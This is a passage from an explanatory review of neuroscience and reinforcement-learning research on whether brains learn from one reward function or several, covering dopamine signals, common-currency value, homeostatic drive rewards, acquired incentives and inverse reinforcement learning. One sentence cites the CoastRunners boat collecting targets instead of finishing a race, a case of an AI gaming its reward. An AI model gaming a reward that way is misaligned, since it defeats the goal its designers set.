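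This is strong evidence against a single teaching signal for all learning, but it is little evidence for or against a single reward function. The second learner is a kind of module, but it has no reward of its own. The evidence that it ignores reward is also weaker because Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose sensors did pick up reward responses. They reasoned that the sensors had missed the tail of the striatum, and they checked the sensor positions in six of these mice. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* (2022), an earlier mouse study, also concludes that dopamine in this area does not seem to encode a reward prediction error, but it reports responses to the tones themselves and a larger response to reward than to its absence. Other laboratories have found responses to threats there, as Greenstreet and colleagues did in some of the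 same mice.

In rats, dopamine also signals errors about things that have no obvious value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, first let rats learn that one neutral cue predicted another, and later introduced a reward. In both areas of the striatum they recorded, dopamine followed errors about the neutral cues as well as the reward. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, changed either the number of drops a rat received or their flavour. Dopamine neurons fired more at extra drops, as the formula predicts, but also at a new flavour. If the rat values both flavours equally, δ should be zero when only the flavour changes. A brain area that receives such a signal would need some other way to tell a new flavour from extra drops.

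Dopamine neurons can also differ in the direction of their response. *Frustrative nonreward* (2026), a review, describes a group of dopamine neurons in rats that fire more, not less, when an expected reward fails to arrive. Dopamine signals also vary by brain region. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine at several sites at once during conditioning. Dopamine mostly reflected reward prediction error in the striatum, but depended more on stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala.

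Some researchers want to drop the reward prediction error altogether. In Vijay Namboodiri's alternative, dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back for its cause. His team found that this model predicted dopamine release better than the classic one in 11 experiments. In one, the dopamine response to repeated, unexpected sugar grew, whereas the classic model predicts that it should shrink. Joe Paton, whose group ran the same tests, told The Transmitter that prediction error models can explain most of the data, though his group had not yet published this. This dispute over what dopamine teaches does not settle how many teaching signals there are, because a brain could broadcast Namboodiri's signal as uniformly as a prediction error.

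### A separate value for each hand

The closest human evidence for modular learning comes from a brain-imaging experiment by Gershman, Pesaran and Daw (2009). People chose with their left and right hands at the same time and received separate reward feedback for each hand. A learner could treat every pair of movements as one action with one value, or learn separate values for each hand's movements. The second method needs far fewer values, which is also the saving Humphrys sought by splitting up a state space.

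A model with separate values for each hand described people's choices better. Activity related to prediction errors in the striatum also differed somewhat between the two sides of the brain depending on which hand was involved, which suggests that the teaching signals were at least partly separate. But both hands earned the same kind of reward, so the experiment does not show two reward functions. Each hand was also scored separately, which showed people how to divide the task. They might not have found that division if a single reward had followed both movements.

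### A common currency for choice

Someone who chooses between a sandwich and a concert ticket has to compare them. According to the *common currency* view, the brain does this by assigning each a value on a single scale that covers every kind of good. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that the main area for such a scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

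MindBlog's *where our brain computes value* (2009) describes a typical experiment in which people in a scanner made real purchasing decisions about food, other goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one part of the cortex tracked the value they put on items in all three categories. In Shuster and Levy (2018), *Common Sense in Choice*, people chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard described. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could predict the lottery's value from activity in the spoken trials, and vice versa. Visual and auditory areas also had their own value signals, so a shared scale can exist alongside separate ones.

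Recordings from single neurons also suggest that the brain compares options on one scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, review evidence that neurons in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex encode the value that a monkey assigns to different goods while choosing. But a common scale for choice doesn't show that the monkey learned those values from a single reward, because separate modules could supply them.

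### Hayden and Niv's objection

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that activity in these areas correlates with value but deny that this shows that the brain calculates value. By value they mean a number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers all goods and does not depend on the alternatives. They allow that the brain can calculate such numbers when it needs to, and argue only that it doesn't do so by default.

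Their first difficulty is that researchers can only infer value from choices, which also depend on attention, habit and the animal's previous choice. A researcher could say that each of these influences changes the apple's value, but a value that shifts to fit every choice explains nothing. To show that a neuron encodes value and not mere preference, researchers would have to find that its activity follows value when the two differ, but they have no separate measure of value.

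Hayden and Niv also cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people's valuations depend on how the experimenter elicits them, and proposed that people construct preferences on the spot. If the brain looked up a stored number instead, the method should not affect the valuation.

The neurons often behave as if they were comparing options. In monkey recordings from 1999, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. In a later experiment, researchers could tell from neural activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, a monkey was being offered. But they could also do this if the brain had an unrelated label for each amount. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.05 ml together should produce the same activity as one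 offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it.

They propose instead that animals learn policies directly. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, a critic predicts how much reward will follow from each state and computes the prediction error. An actor then makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses an action that yields the most juice, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the last two are equally good.

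People sometimes choose in the way this predicts. In a 2015 experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which option in one pair brought rewards more often and which option in another pair brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair. They tended to pick the one from the punishing pair, although it sometimes brought a punishment and the other sometimes brought a reward. They seem to have kept the habit of choosing that option but lost track of its value.

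That result is stronger evidence against an absolute scale than against the brain calculating values at all. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe a similar experiment in which people learned about outcomes of 14 to 50 points in one set of options and 14 to 86 in another. When people later chose between options from different sets, they went by how good each option had been within its own set. Moneta and colleagues take this to mean that the brain rescales values to fit the context. A brain that did so would still calculate values, but values from different contexts would not be comparable.

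### Replies from defenders of value

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) answers Hayden and Niv by distinguishing between an agent that uses a common currency when it decides and one that uses it only while it learns. An algorithm that learns a policy directly still raises or lowers the weight of each action according to the total reward that followed. That total adds up every kind of reward, so on this account the algorithm depends on a common currency even if the agent never uses one when it acts.

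Sripada also argues, less convincingly, that an optimal policy carries information about value because it shows which actions earn the most. By his own definition, a common currency has to represent how much better one option is than another, and the actor's weights in the juice example do not. His argument about learning is stronger, but in making it he concedes much of Hayden and Niv's position. They objected to a single scale for choice, and had already noted that reinforcement learning presupposes some common measure of reward. Sripada defends a single reward function as an assumption of the algorithm. None of this shows that a brain that learns policies must learn them all from the same total, since each of several modules could learn a policy from its own reward.

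For choices that depend on comparing goods, Sripada relies partly on what he calls the "How else?" argument. An animal with a common scale needs only ten values to compare ten kinds of good, whereas an animal without one would need to know how to trade off 45 pairs and would have to revise many of those trade-offs whenever one good changed. This is a good reason for a brain to have such a scale, but there are other ways to choose. Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of honeybees picks a new home without any bee working out what a site is worth overall. Potential sites differ in about 20 respects, and each scout roughly assesses three or four of these. The scouts then compete to attract followers until one site wins.

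Sripada has a better answer to the evidence that context changes people's choices. Economists use utility to describe consistent preferences, so inconsistent choices count against their theory. But a quantity that the brain actually calculates can be biased, noisy or rescaled and still determine what the animal does. Sripada also accepts that the common currency view could turn out to be false in some areas of psychology.

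Moneta and colleagues report an experiment that partly supports both sides. People learned the values of certain colours and directions of movement, then chose between moving, coloured stimuli when only one of the two features counted. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex carried information about which feature was relevant, as well as the values of both the relevant and irrelevant features. When the signal for the current task was strong, the irrelevant value had less influence. This somewhat resembles two modules and an arbitrator. However, they point out that artificial networks trained to maximise one reward develop similar mixtures of value and context, so such a mixture is not evidence of separate rewards.

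### Testing for one reward function

Most of these experiments offered one kind of reward at a time, so they cannot show whether the brain has one reward function or several. For example, the dopamine neurons of mice in the virtual corridor responded similarly to water, but water was the only reward the mice could earn.

Evidence from songbirds is more suggestive. Jesse Goldberg and his colleagues found that dopamine signals errors in a bird's own singing as it learns a song. When a potential mate responded to a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his own singing, and responded to her call instead. He might have separate rewards for drinking, singing and courtship, with a switch that lets one through at a time. But a single reward function could produce the same result if the state included the female's presence, just as it can assign more reward to a meal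 when the state includes hunger.

Swapping rewards of equal worth could show whether the brain uses a single reward function or separate modules. Suppose an animal expects food worth 1 and receives water worth 1, in an experiment that keeps hunger and thirst steady. With a single reward function, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. With separate modules, the errors are −1 for food and +1 for water, which would cancel out in an average over all the neurons. Daw and his colleagues mention conditioning experiments in which different good or bad outcomes can substitute for one another, which favours a single reward. The flavour experiment by Takahashi and colleagues comes close to this swap and did find a response. However, the neurons also respond to other kinds of surprise, and a new flavour of the same food is a much smaller change than water in place of a meal.

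## How animals generate their own rewards

To swap food for water of equal worth, a researcher would have to know how much the animal values each at that moment. The prediction error formula can't supply those values, because the reward r is one of its inputs. When a monkey gets a bit of juice, it receives only a taste, and the researcher assigns the reward of 1.

### The reward paradox

The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations, and an animal has to work out for itself how good they are. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the *reward paradox*. By contrast, a program that learns a video game receives changes in the score directly, through a separate input. A person playing the same game sees only the screen and, like the animal, has to interpret what they sense: they must read the score and care about it.

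One explanation is that evolution supplied the reward function, in the form of circuits that turn certain sensations into rewards. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it is enough, because a hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. Standard theory can treat hunger as part of the environment, but they find it harder to say the same of moods and moral attitudes. The state can include moods just as it can include hunger, which weakens their objection but doesn't explain where the reward function comes from.

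They also note that points in a game have no further effect once the program has learned from them, whereas food stays in the body and changes how rewarding the next meal is.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives, which arise when the body moves away from its desired condition. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a reward function.

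Each variable that the body regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature, has a current level hᵢ and a *set-point* hᵢ*, the level the animal acts to maintain. The *drive* measures how far all the levels together, H, are from their set-points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

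r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the animal's state and its set-points. Suppose the set-points for water and food are both 5, and the animal has 1 unit of water and 4 of food. The deficits are 4 and 1, so the drive is √(16 + 1), about 4.12. One unit of water reduces the drive to √(9 + 1), about 3.16, for a reward of about 0.96. One unit of food would instead reduce it to √16 = 4, for a reward of about 0.12.

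| Water level | Food level | Reward for one unit of water | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.41 | 1 |

So several needs can yield a single number, and an animal built this way would be a single-reward agent. But the reward for food depends on the animal's other needs. The same unit of food earns 0.12 for the thirsty animal in the first row and 1 for the animal in the last row, which has drunk enough. Drinking past the set-point is punishing. In the first row, a drink of 4 units earns 3.12, while a drink of 8 earns nothing, because it leaves the animal as far above the set-point as it was below. Keramati and Gutkin offer this rise and fall in reward as a test of their theory, since earlier models that multiplied reward by hunger predict that reward increases in a straight line with the amount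 consumed.

The choice n = m = 2 is flawed because an animal with only one unmet need would value every unit equally until it reached the set-point. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, a unit of water is worth 7 to an animal whose only deficit is 4 units of water, and 1 to an animal whose only deficit is 1 unit. Under this condition, the reward grows with portion size and deprivation, and shrinks when another need is pressing. The animal also avoids gambles, because a rare large deviation is worse than frequent small ones. Each of these effects fits known behaviour. For instance, hungrier rats work harder for food, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

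The exponent m also determines whether separate modules could compute the reward. If m is 1, the drive is a sum with one term for each need, and a food module could compute its own share of the reward without any information about thirst. If m is greater than 1, the value of food depends on thirst, so the food module would need information about both. Keramati and Gutkin need m > 1 to explain why one need suppresses the appetite for other things. However, a hungry animal might neglect sex because its food module is controlling its behavior, so the suppression does not show that the brain combines its needs into one drive.

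### Why the route matters

Each reward here is the fall in drive at that step, so the rewards along any route add up to the total fall in drive. Suppose the drive starts at 4. If it falls to 2 and then to 0, the rewards are 2 and 2. If it first rises to 6 and then falls to 0, the rewards are −2 and 6. Both routes total 4, although the second might kill the animal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the detour is worth −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4.

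Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result for routes that end at the set-point. If D₀ is the drive at the start,

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of the later drives.

When γ is below 1, maximising reward is therefore the same as minimising deviation from the set-point. They infer that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy. This inference holds only if rewards are changes in drive. If an animal instead received a penalty equal to its current drive at every step, it would prefer the direct route even without discounting, because its penalties would total 2 instead of 6.

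The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises, which Hull's version did not. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduces the total deviation from normal temperature.

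An animal can't learn by trial and error that a body temperature above 45°C is fatal, but Keramati and Gutkin argue that it doesn't have to. They started a simulated agent 30 units from its set-point with no knowledge of which actions were good, and in a million steps it never got more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 such agents, each followed for 1,500 steps, the furthest reached 61 units. But each action moved the agent by only one unit, so it had many chances to feel the punishment for moving away and turn back, which an animal at the edge of a cliff doesn't have.

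### Taste as an estimate of need

Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food long before digestion has reduced any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect of food and drink from taste and smell and computes the reward from that estimate.

Their main evidence is an experiment from 1969 in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. When the researchers combined the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount of water, regardless of how much came by each route. An outcome can therefore satisfy an animal's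 need without rewarding the action that produced it.

This makes the animal's reward a proxy for what its body needs, which can go wrong. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, much as the boat in CoastRunners collected targets that did nothing to finish the race. For very palatable foods, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward, which has the same effect as raising the set-point. For example, if the drive is the square of a single deficit, the set-point is 5 and each portion adds one unit, a bonus of 2 makes the animal behave as if its set-point were 6. The bonus reproduces overeating, but it also implies that animals work for pleasure even when they have no need, as Hull's critics had argued. Juechems and Summerfield likewise accept that "liking" alone drives some behaviour.

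Another experiment suggests that animals have to learn how their needs affect the value of food. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes how hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and the researcher then fed one group until they were full. When the lever no longer delivered anything, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. The full rats stopped only after a few trials in which pressing produced food again. If they had recalculated the value of food from their current hunger, they would have pressed less from the start.

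The brain has connections that could carry information about need to the reward system. Neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors the body's condition, become active with hunger and excite dopamine neurons. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, also excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. This evidence supports a link between need and reward but doesn't test the formula. Most of the evidence in the 2014 paper comes from simulations that reproduce known results. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) later applied the theory to dopamine responses that vary with an animal's need for salt.

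### Money and status as set-points

Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge. Juechems and Summerfield propose such an extension, in which people learn new set-points for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and progress towards any of these produces reward in the same way that a drink of water does.

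Their example is a student choosing a career. A standard planner would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. Instead, the student decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that, such as studying for her exams instead of going out. This is a more plausible account of how people plan, but it doesn't explain how they choose the goal, which is the hardest part.

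Money is hard to explain with a set-point, because getting richer does not always reduce the desire for more. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers who tended to stop work once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. This is some evidence of a set-point for daily earnings, but not for wealth over a lifetime.

Brain imaging supports parts of the proposal. In one experiment, people made a series of unrelated gambles, so they had no reason to keep track of their winnings, but activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex still followed the running total. In another, people earned a bonus if their total reached a target. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex reflected the gap between their earnings and the target, scaled by how much time was left.

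The closest test was a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. The same rule made the balanced outcome of 4 food and 4 water best. Participants gave about equal weight to what was on offer and to which animal they lacked. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals, and activity in the anterior cingulate tracked the imbalance itself.

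Juechems and Summerfield call this preliminary evidence, partly because both animals were ultimately converted into money. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the targets and paid people to meet them. The experiments show that the brain can represent the distance to a goal, but not that people form their own set-points or that a shrinking distance is the reward they learn from.

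The proposal also replaces the problem of specifying rewards with the problem of specifying goals. Evolution can supply a set-point for hydration, but it did not supply one for becoming a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the explanation is circular if people choose goals for the reward they bring and reward is progress towards a goal. They suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals, and that other goals come from friends and advertising, but they admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

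### How neutral things become rewards

Rigoli distinguishes *innate incentives*, such as food and pain, from *acquired incentives*, which start out neutral and become things the animal wants or avoids for their own sake. It is hard to tell an acquired incentive from a mere means. For example, someone who works for money may want the money itself or only what it buys.

Researchers can separate the two by spoiling the original reward. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar with a chemical that made them ill, so that they no longer valued the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had entered their reward function.

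Alternatively, the cue may have a high learned value without being a reward itself, like the flash of light that came before the monkeys' juice. When pressing the lever produces the cue, the positive prediction error strengthens the pressing. Illness after sugar doesn't change the cue's learned value unless the rat meets the cue again. An agent with a fixed reward function would therefore behave just like Parkinson's rats. Rigoli also describes the first step this way, with a rule that moves the cue's value towards the reward that follows it, but he argues that the learned value then becomes part of the reward function that the rat uses to plan. He considers a definition of reward that excludes such values too strict.

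Whether acquired incentives last could help to decide between these accounts. A learned value should fade if the cue keeps appearing without food, and animals do gradually stop working for such cues, which favours a fixed reward function. But responses that have faded in one place can return in another, and Rigoli notes that people largely keep the ethical values they acquire when young. Nobody has yet established whether acquired incentives also return after they fade.

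People may also adopt rewards by watching others, which Rigoli calls *imitative incentive learning*. His best evidence is a 2008 experiment with children aged three to five. At first, receiving a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their performance. It did after they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. The discs had never led to anything else the children wanted, so Rigoli infers that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake. But after seeing others collect discs, the children might reasonably have suspected that the discs could get them something else.

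If either process does change the reward function, then evolution specifies only part of it, and experience and other people determine the rest. Rigoli suggests that this is useful because working out how every action leads to food or safety would take too much computation, so it helps to treat something that usually leads to them as a goal in itself. The disadvantage is that an animal may keep pursuing that goal after it has stopped being useful, as the rats did with the cue.

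### Innate reward circuits

Evolution may also have built many specialised mechanisms instead of one general formula. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain optimises many different cost functions, which vary between brain areas and over development. A cost function is a quantity that learning reduces, and it need not involve reward. For example, a brain area could learn to predict the next sound by reducing its prediction error, whether or not the sounds are good or bad for the animal.

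In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes identifies the brain's reward function with innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, basal ganglia and other areas learn from it. He thinks neuroscientists who work on AI study that learning at length but almost entirely neglect the reward function. He wants to know how it leads people, at least sometimes, to be compassionate and follow norms, because he hopes the answer will help people design rewards for future AI agents.

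The evidence for these circuits is uneven. Juechems and Summerfield consider it beyond doubt that basic physiological drives have dedicated mechanisms. For social motives, Rigoli cites findings that very young children spontaneously help and seek bonds with adults in every culture studied. This makes an innate contribution likely, but it doesn't identify a circuit. Curiosity also appears early, but Rigoli thinks it may be better classified as acquired, because a toy's appeal depends on whether the child has seen it before. Byrnes calls his account of social instincts a set of hypotheses that need experimental data, especially maps of the connections between neurons. According to a reply below his post, it is controversial whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because researchers define the term more or less broadly.

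Even if the brain has a separate circuit for each drive, it might not have separate rewards. Byrnes describes one reward function containing many drives, whereas cost functions that differ between brain areas would be closer to modules. To find out which is right, researchers would have to trace the signals for hunger, thirst and company to see whether they combine before the brain learns from them.

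## Whether a human reward function can be read off behaviour

Researchers can't trace all of a person's reward signals in daily life, but they can watch what the person does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wanted to use it in 2000 to model how people and animals learn, and to supply artificial agents with a reward function. An agent could copy the behaviour instead, but a robot that had only copied someone's route around the furniture would fail when the furniture moved. If it had learned that the person dislikes bumping into things, it could plan a new route.

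### Working backwards from behaviour

The observer has to assume something about how the person plans. If people always took the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Most methods therefore assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they take better actions more often but not always:

P(a in state s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. In the middle cell of the five-cell corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-value is 0.9 for going down and 0.73 for going up. The person goes down 50 per cent of the time with β = 0, 54 per cent with β = 1, and 85 per cent with β = 10. The inverse method tries different reward functions and keeps the one that makes the observed steps most probable.

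Even if the assumption is right, some features of the reward stay hidden. A reward of 1 with β = 10 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 10 with β = 1, which is harmless because the person's preferences are the same in both cases. An observer also can't detect shaping bonuses that leave the optimal policy unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a proof that, for a noisily rational planner in a known environment, behaviour determines the reward function except for such bonuses, however much data the observer has. A reward function learned in one building may therefore fail in another, but watching the person in several different environments can fix this. The 2026 review cites a proof that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, the learned reward will work in new ones even if it isn't fully identified.

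### An agent with three buttons

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help an observer infer their reward function if the observer is unsure how the person plans. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with an imaginary agent called H and three buttons. H presses button 0 every turn until someone outside presses button X. It then presses button 1 every turn until another press of X switches it back. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts off. This is H's entire program, so an observer who knows it already knows everything about H's behaviour.

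Armstrong gives three natural accounts of what H wants. H may want to press button 0, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it, as a release from annoying social obligations would. Or X may change which button H enjoys pressing, so that H always does what it wants. The table shows H's total reward over ten turns if each press it wants is worth 1.

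| What H wants to press | No press of X | One press of X, after turn 5 | One press of X, before turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Button 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Whichever button it is pressing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three accounts fit everything H does, but the right way to help H depends on which is true. If H wants button 0, a helper should guard X. If H wants button 1, the helper should press X at once. A helper who doesn't know which account is true could press X halfway through. H then loses 5 points if it wants one particular button, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

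### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem to people. They model a person as having a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills and biases. The person follows the policy π = p(R). They assume that an observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in any situation, and ask whether the observer can infer p and R from it.

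Behaviour alone does not determine a human's reward function, because any reward function fits any policy. For any policy, there is a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that produces it whatever the reward. In a less artificial example, someone who keeps losing at chess could be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a general result about an agent trying to help a human. If the agent has no information about which reward function it should maximise, then for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

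Scientists faced with many theories that fit the same data usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces π regardless.
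- The person receives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person receives −1 for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The shortest explanation of the person's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. A few lines of code can apply the planner to the reward function to get π, and a few more can turn π into any of the absurd explanations, so none of the absurd explanations can be much longer than the shortest one.

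An observer could rule out these three explanations, but another is harder to reject. Suppose a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour is that they want to be happy and make the usual human mistakes. The same behaviour results if the sign of the reward is reversed and the person's planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This person wants to be miserable, but fails in exactly the way that makes them look like someone who wants to be happy. The reversal adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it.

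Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less convincingly, that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what each person would pay, but not how much of that amount reflects a preference and how much is a mistake. A sensible explanation has to add this, but it could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if preferences and mistakes really do produce it. They offer the claim about complexity only as a conjecture, and the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

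In a note on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly apply to the simplicity penalties used in practical machine learning, though he thinks those would probably fail too. All the explanations predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters for helping people but not for predicting them. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict them and attributing preferences to satisfy them.

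### What assumptions about rationality buy

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. It has some support from psychology because it explains several biases that researchers would otherwise have to list one by one. Habits, for example, save people from planning that would take too long. Researchers can also use it to predict new biases and test for them.

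Resource rationality rules out the person who wants to be miserable, since a planner that reliably works against its own reward wastes its resources. It also rules out the person who wants nothing and acts anyway. But it doesn't rule out the person who is rewarded for doing whatever they do, because that person plans perfectly with almost no effort. To exclude this case, the observer must also restrict the reward function, for instance by letting it depend only on a few things such as distance and collisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the utility function needs structure, since an unrestricted one can assign 1 to the exact sequence of actions the person took.

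Experiments can provide evidence about planners. An experimenter can pay people to reach a known goal, record their mistakes, and assume that they make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals. This still assumes that people want the money, which few would dispute.

The assumptions do not have to be exactly right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators who act as if they had a reward function close to the true one, perhaps because they are slightly mistaken about the goal. In new environments, the learned reward does about as well as the demonstrators, apart from the usual error from limited data.

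Large, systematic mistakes are more harmful. Suppose someone wants to stop smoking but gives in on nine evenings out of ten. Fitting a noisily rational model with β = 1 gives smoking a reward 2.2 higher than not smoking, because that difference produces a 0.9 probability of smoking. Another year of the same behaviour would only strengthen this estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes more generally that if the assumed model of decisions is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's.

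Models that account for people's mistakes can be better at inferring rewards from behaviour. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that such work has assumed a person's policy stays the same over time. Such a model could treat a chess beginner who improves over a month as having inconsistent goals.

### Separate rewards for people walking

An observer can also assume that people plan in modules, and then infer a reward for each module. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) did this with 25 students, who walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres in a headset. A grey path led across the room past 12 targets (blue spheres) and 12 obstacles (red cubes). The students were told to follow the path only, to also avoid obstacles, to also collect targets, or to do all three. Each student made four crossings under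 each instruction, with a new layout every time. The students earned no money, but they heard a fanfare when they hit a target and a buzzer when they hit an obstacle, provided the instructions had mentioned that kind of object.

The model has one module each for the path, targets and obstacles. The value that a module gives to an action depends on the distance d to an object after that action:

Q = r × γᵈ

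Each module has its own reward r and discount factor γ. The model adds up the values for all the objects and assumes that the walker is noisily rational about the total. Zhang and colleagues built on an earlier algorithm by Rothkopf and Ballard, who had tested it on a simulated walker. The earlier algorithm considered only the nearest object of each kind.

For each student and instruction, the researchers fitted r and γ to three crossings and used them to predict the fourth. When the students had to do all three tasks, the average rewards, scaled so their absolute values sum to 1, were 0.18 for targets, −0.42 for obstacles and 0.40 for the path, with discount factors of 0.77, 0.68 and 0.94 respectively. If d counts steps, a target two steps away is worth 0.18 × 0.77², or about 0.11, and an obstacle at the same distance is worth about −0.19. The obstacle's value fades faster, so at eight steps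 the target matters slightly more. With a shared discount factor, the obstacle would matter more at every distance.

The researchers measured accuracy by the average angle between the direction the model chose and the direction the student took. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Model | Path | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules with fitted rewards and discount factors | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
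| Modules with fitted discount factors and rewards of 1, −1 or 0 | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Modules with fitted rewards and all discount factors at 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| No modules, with a fixed discount factor | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |

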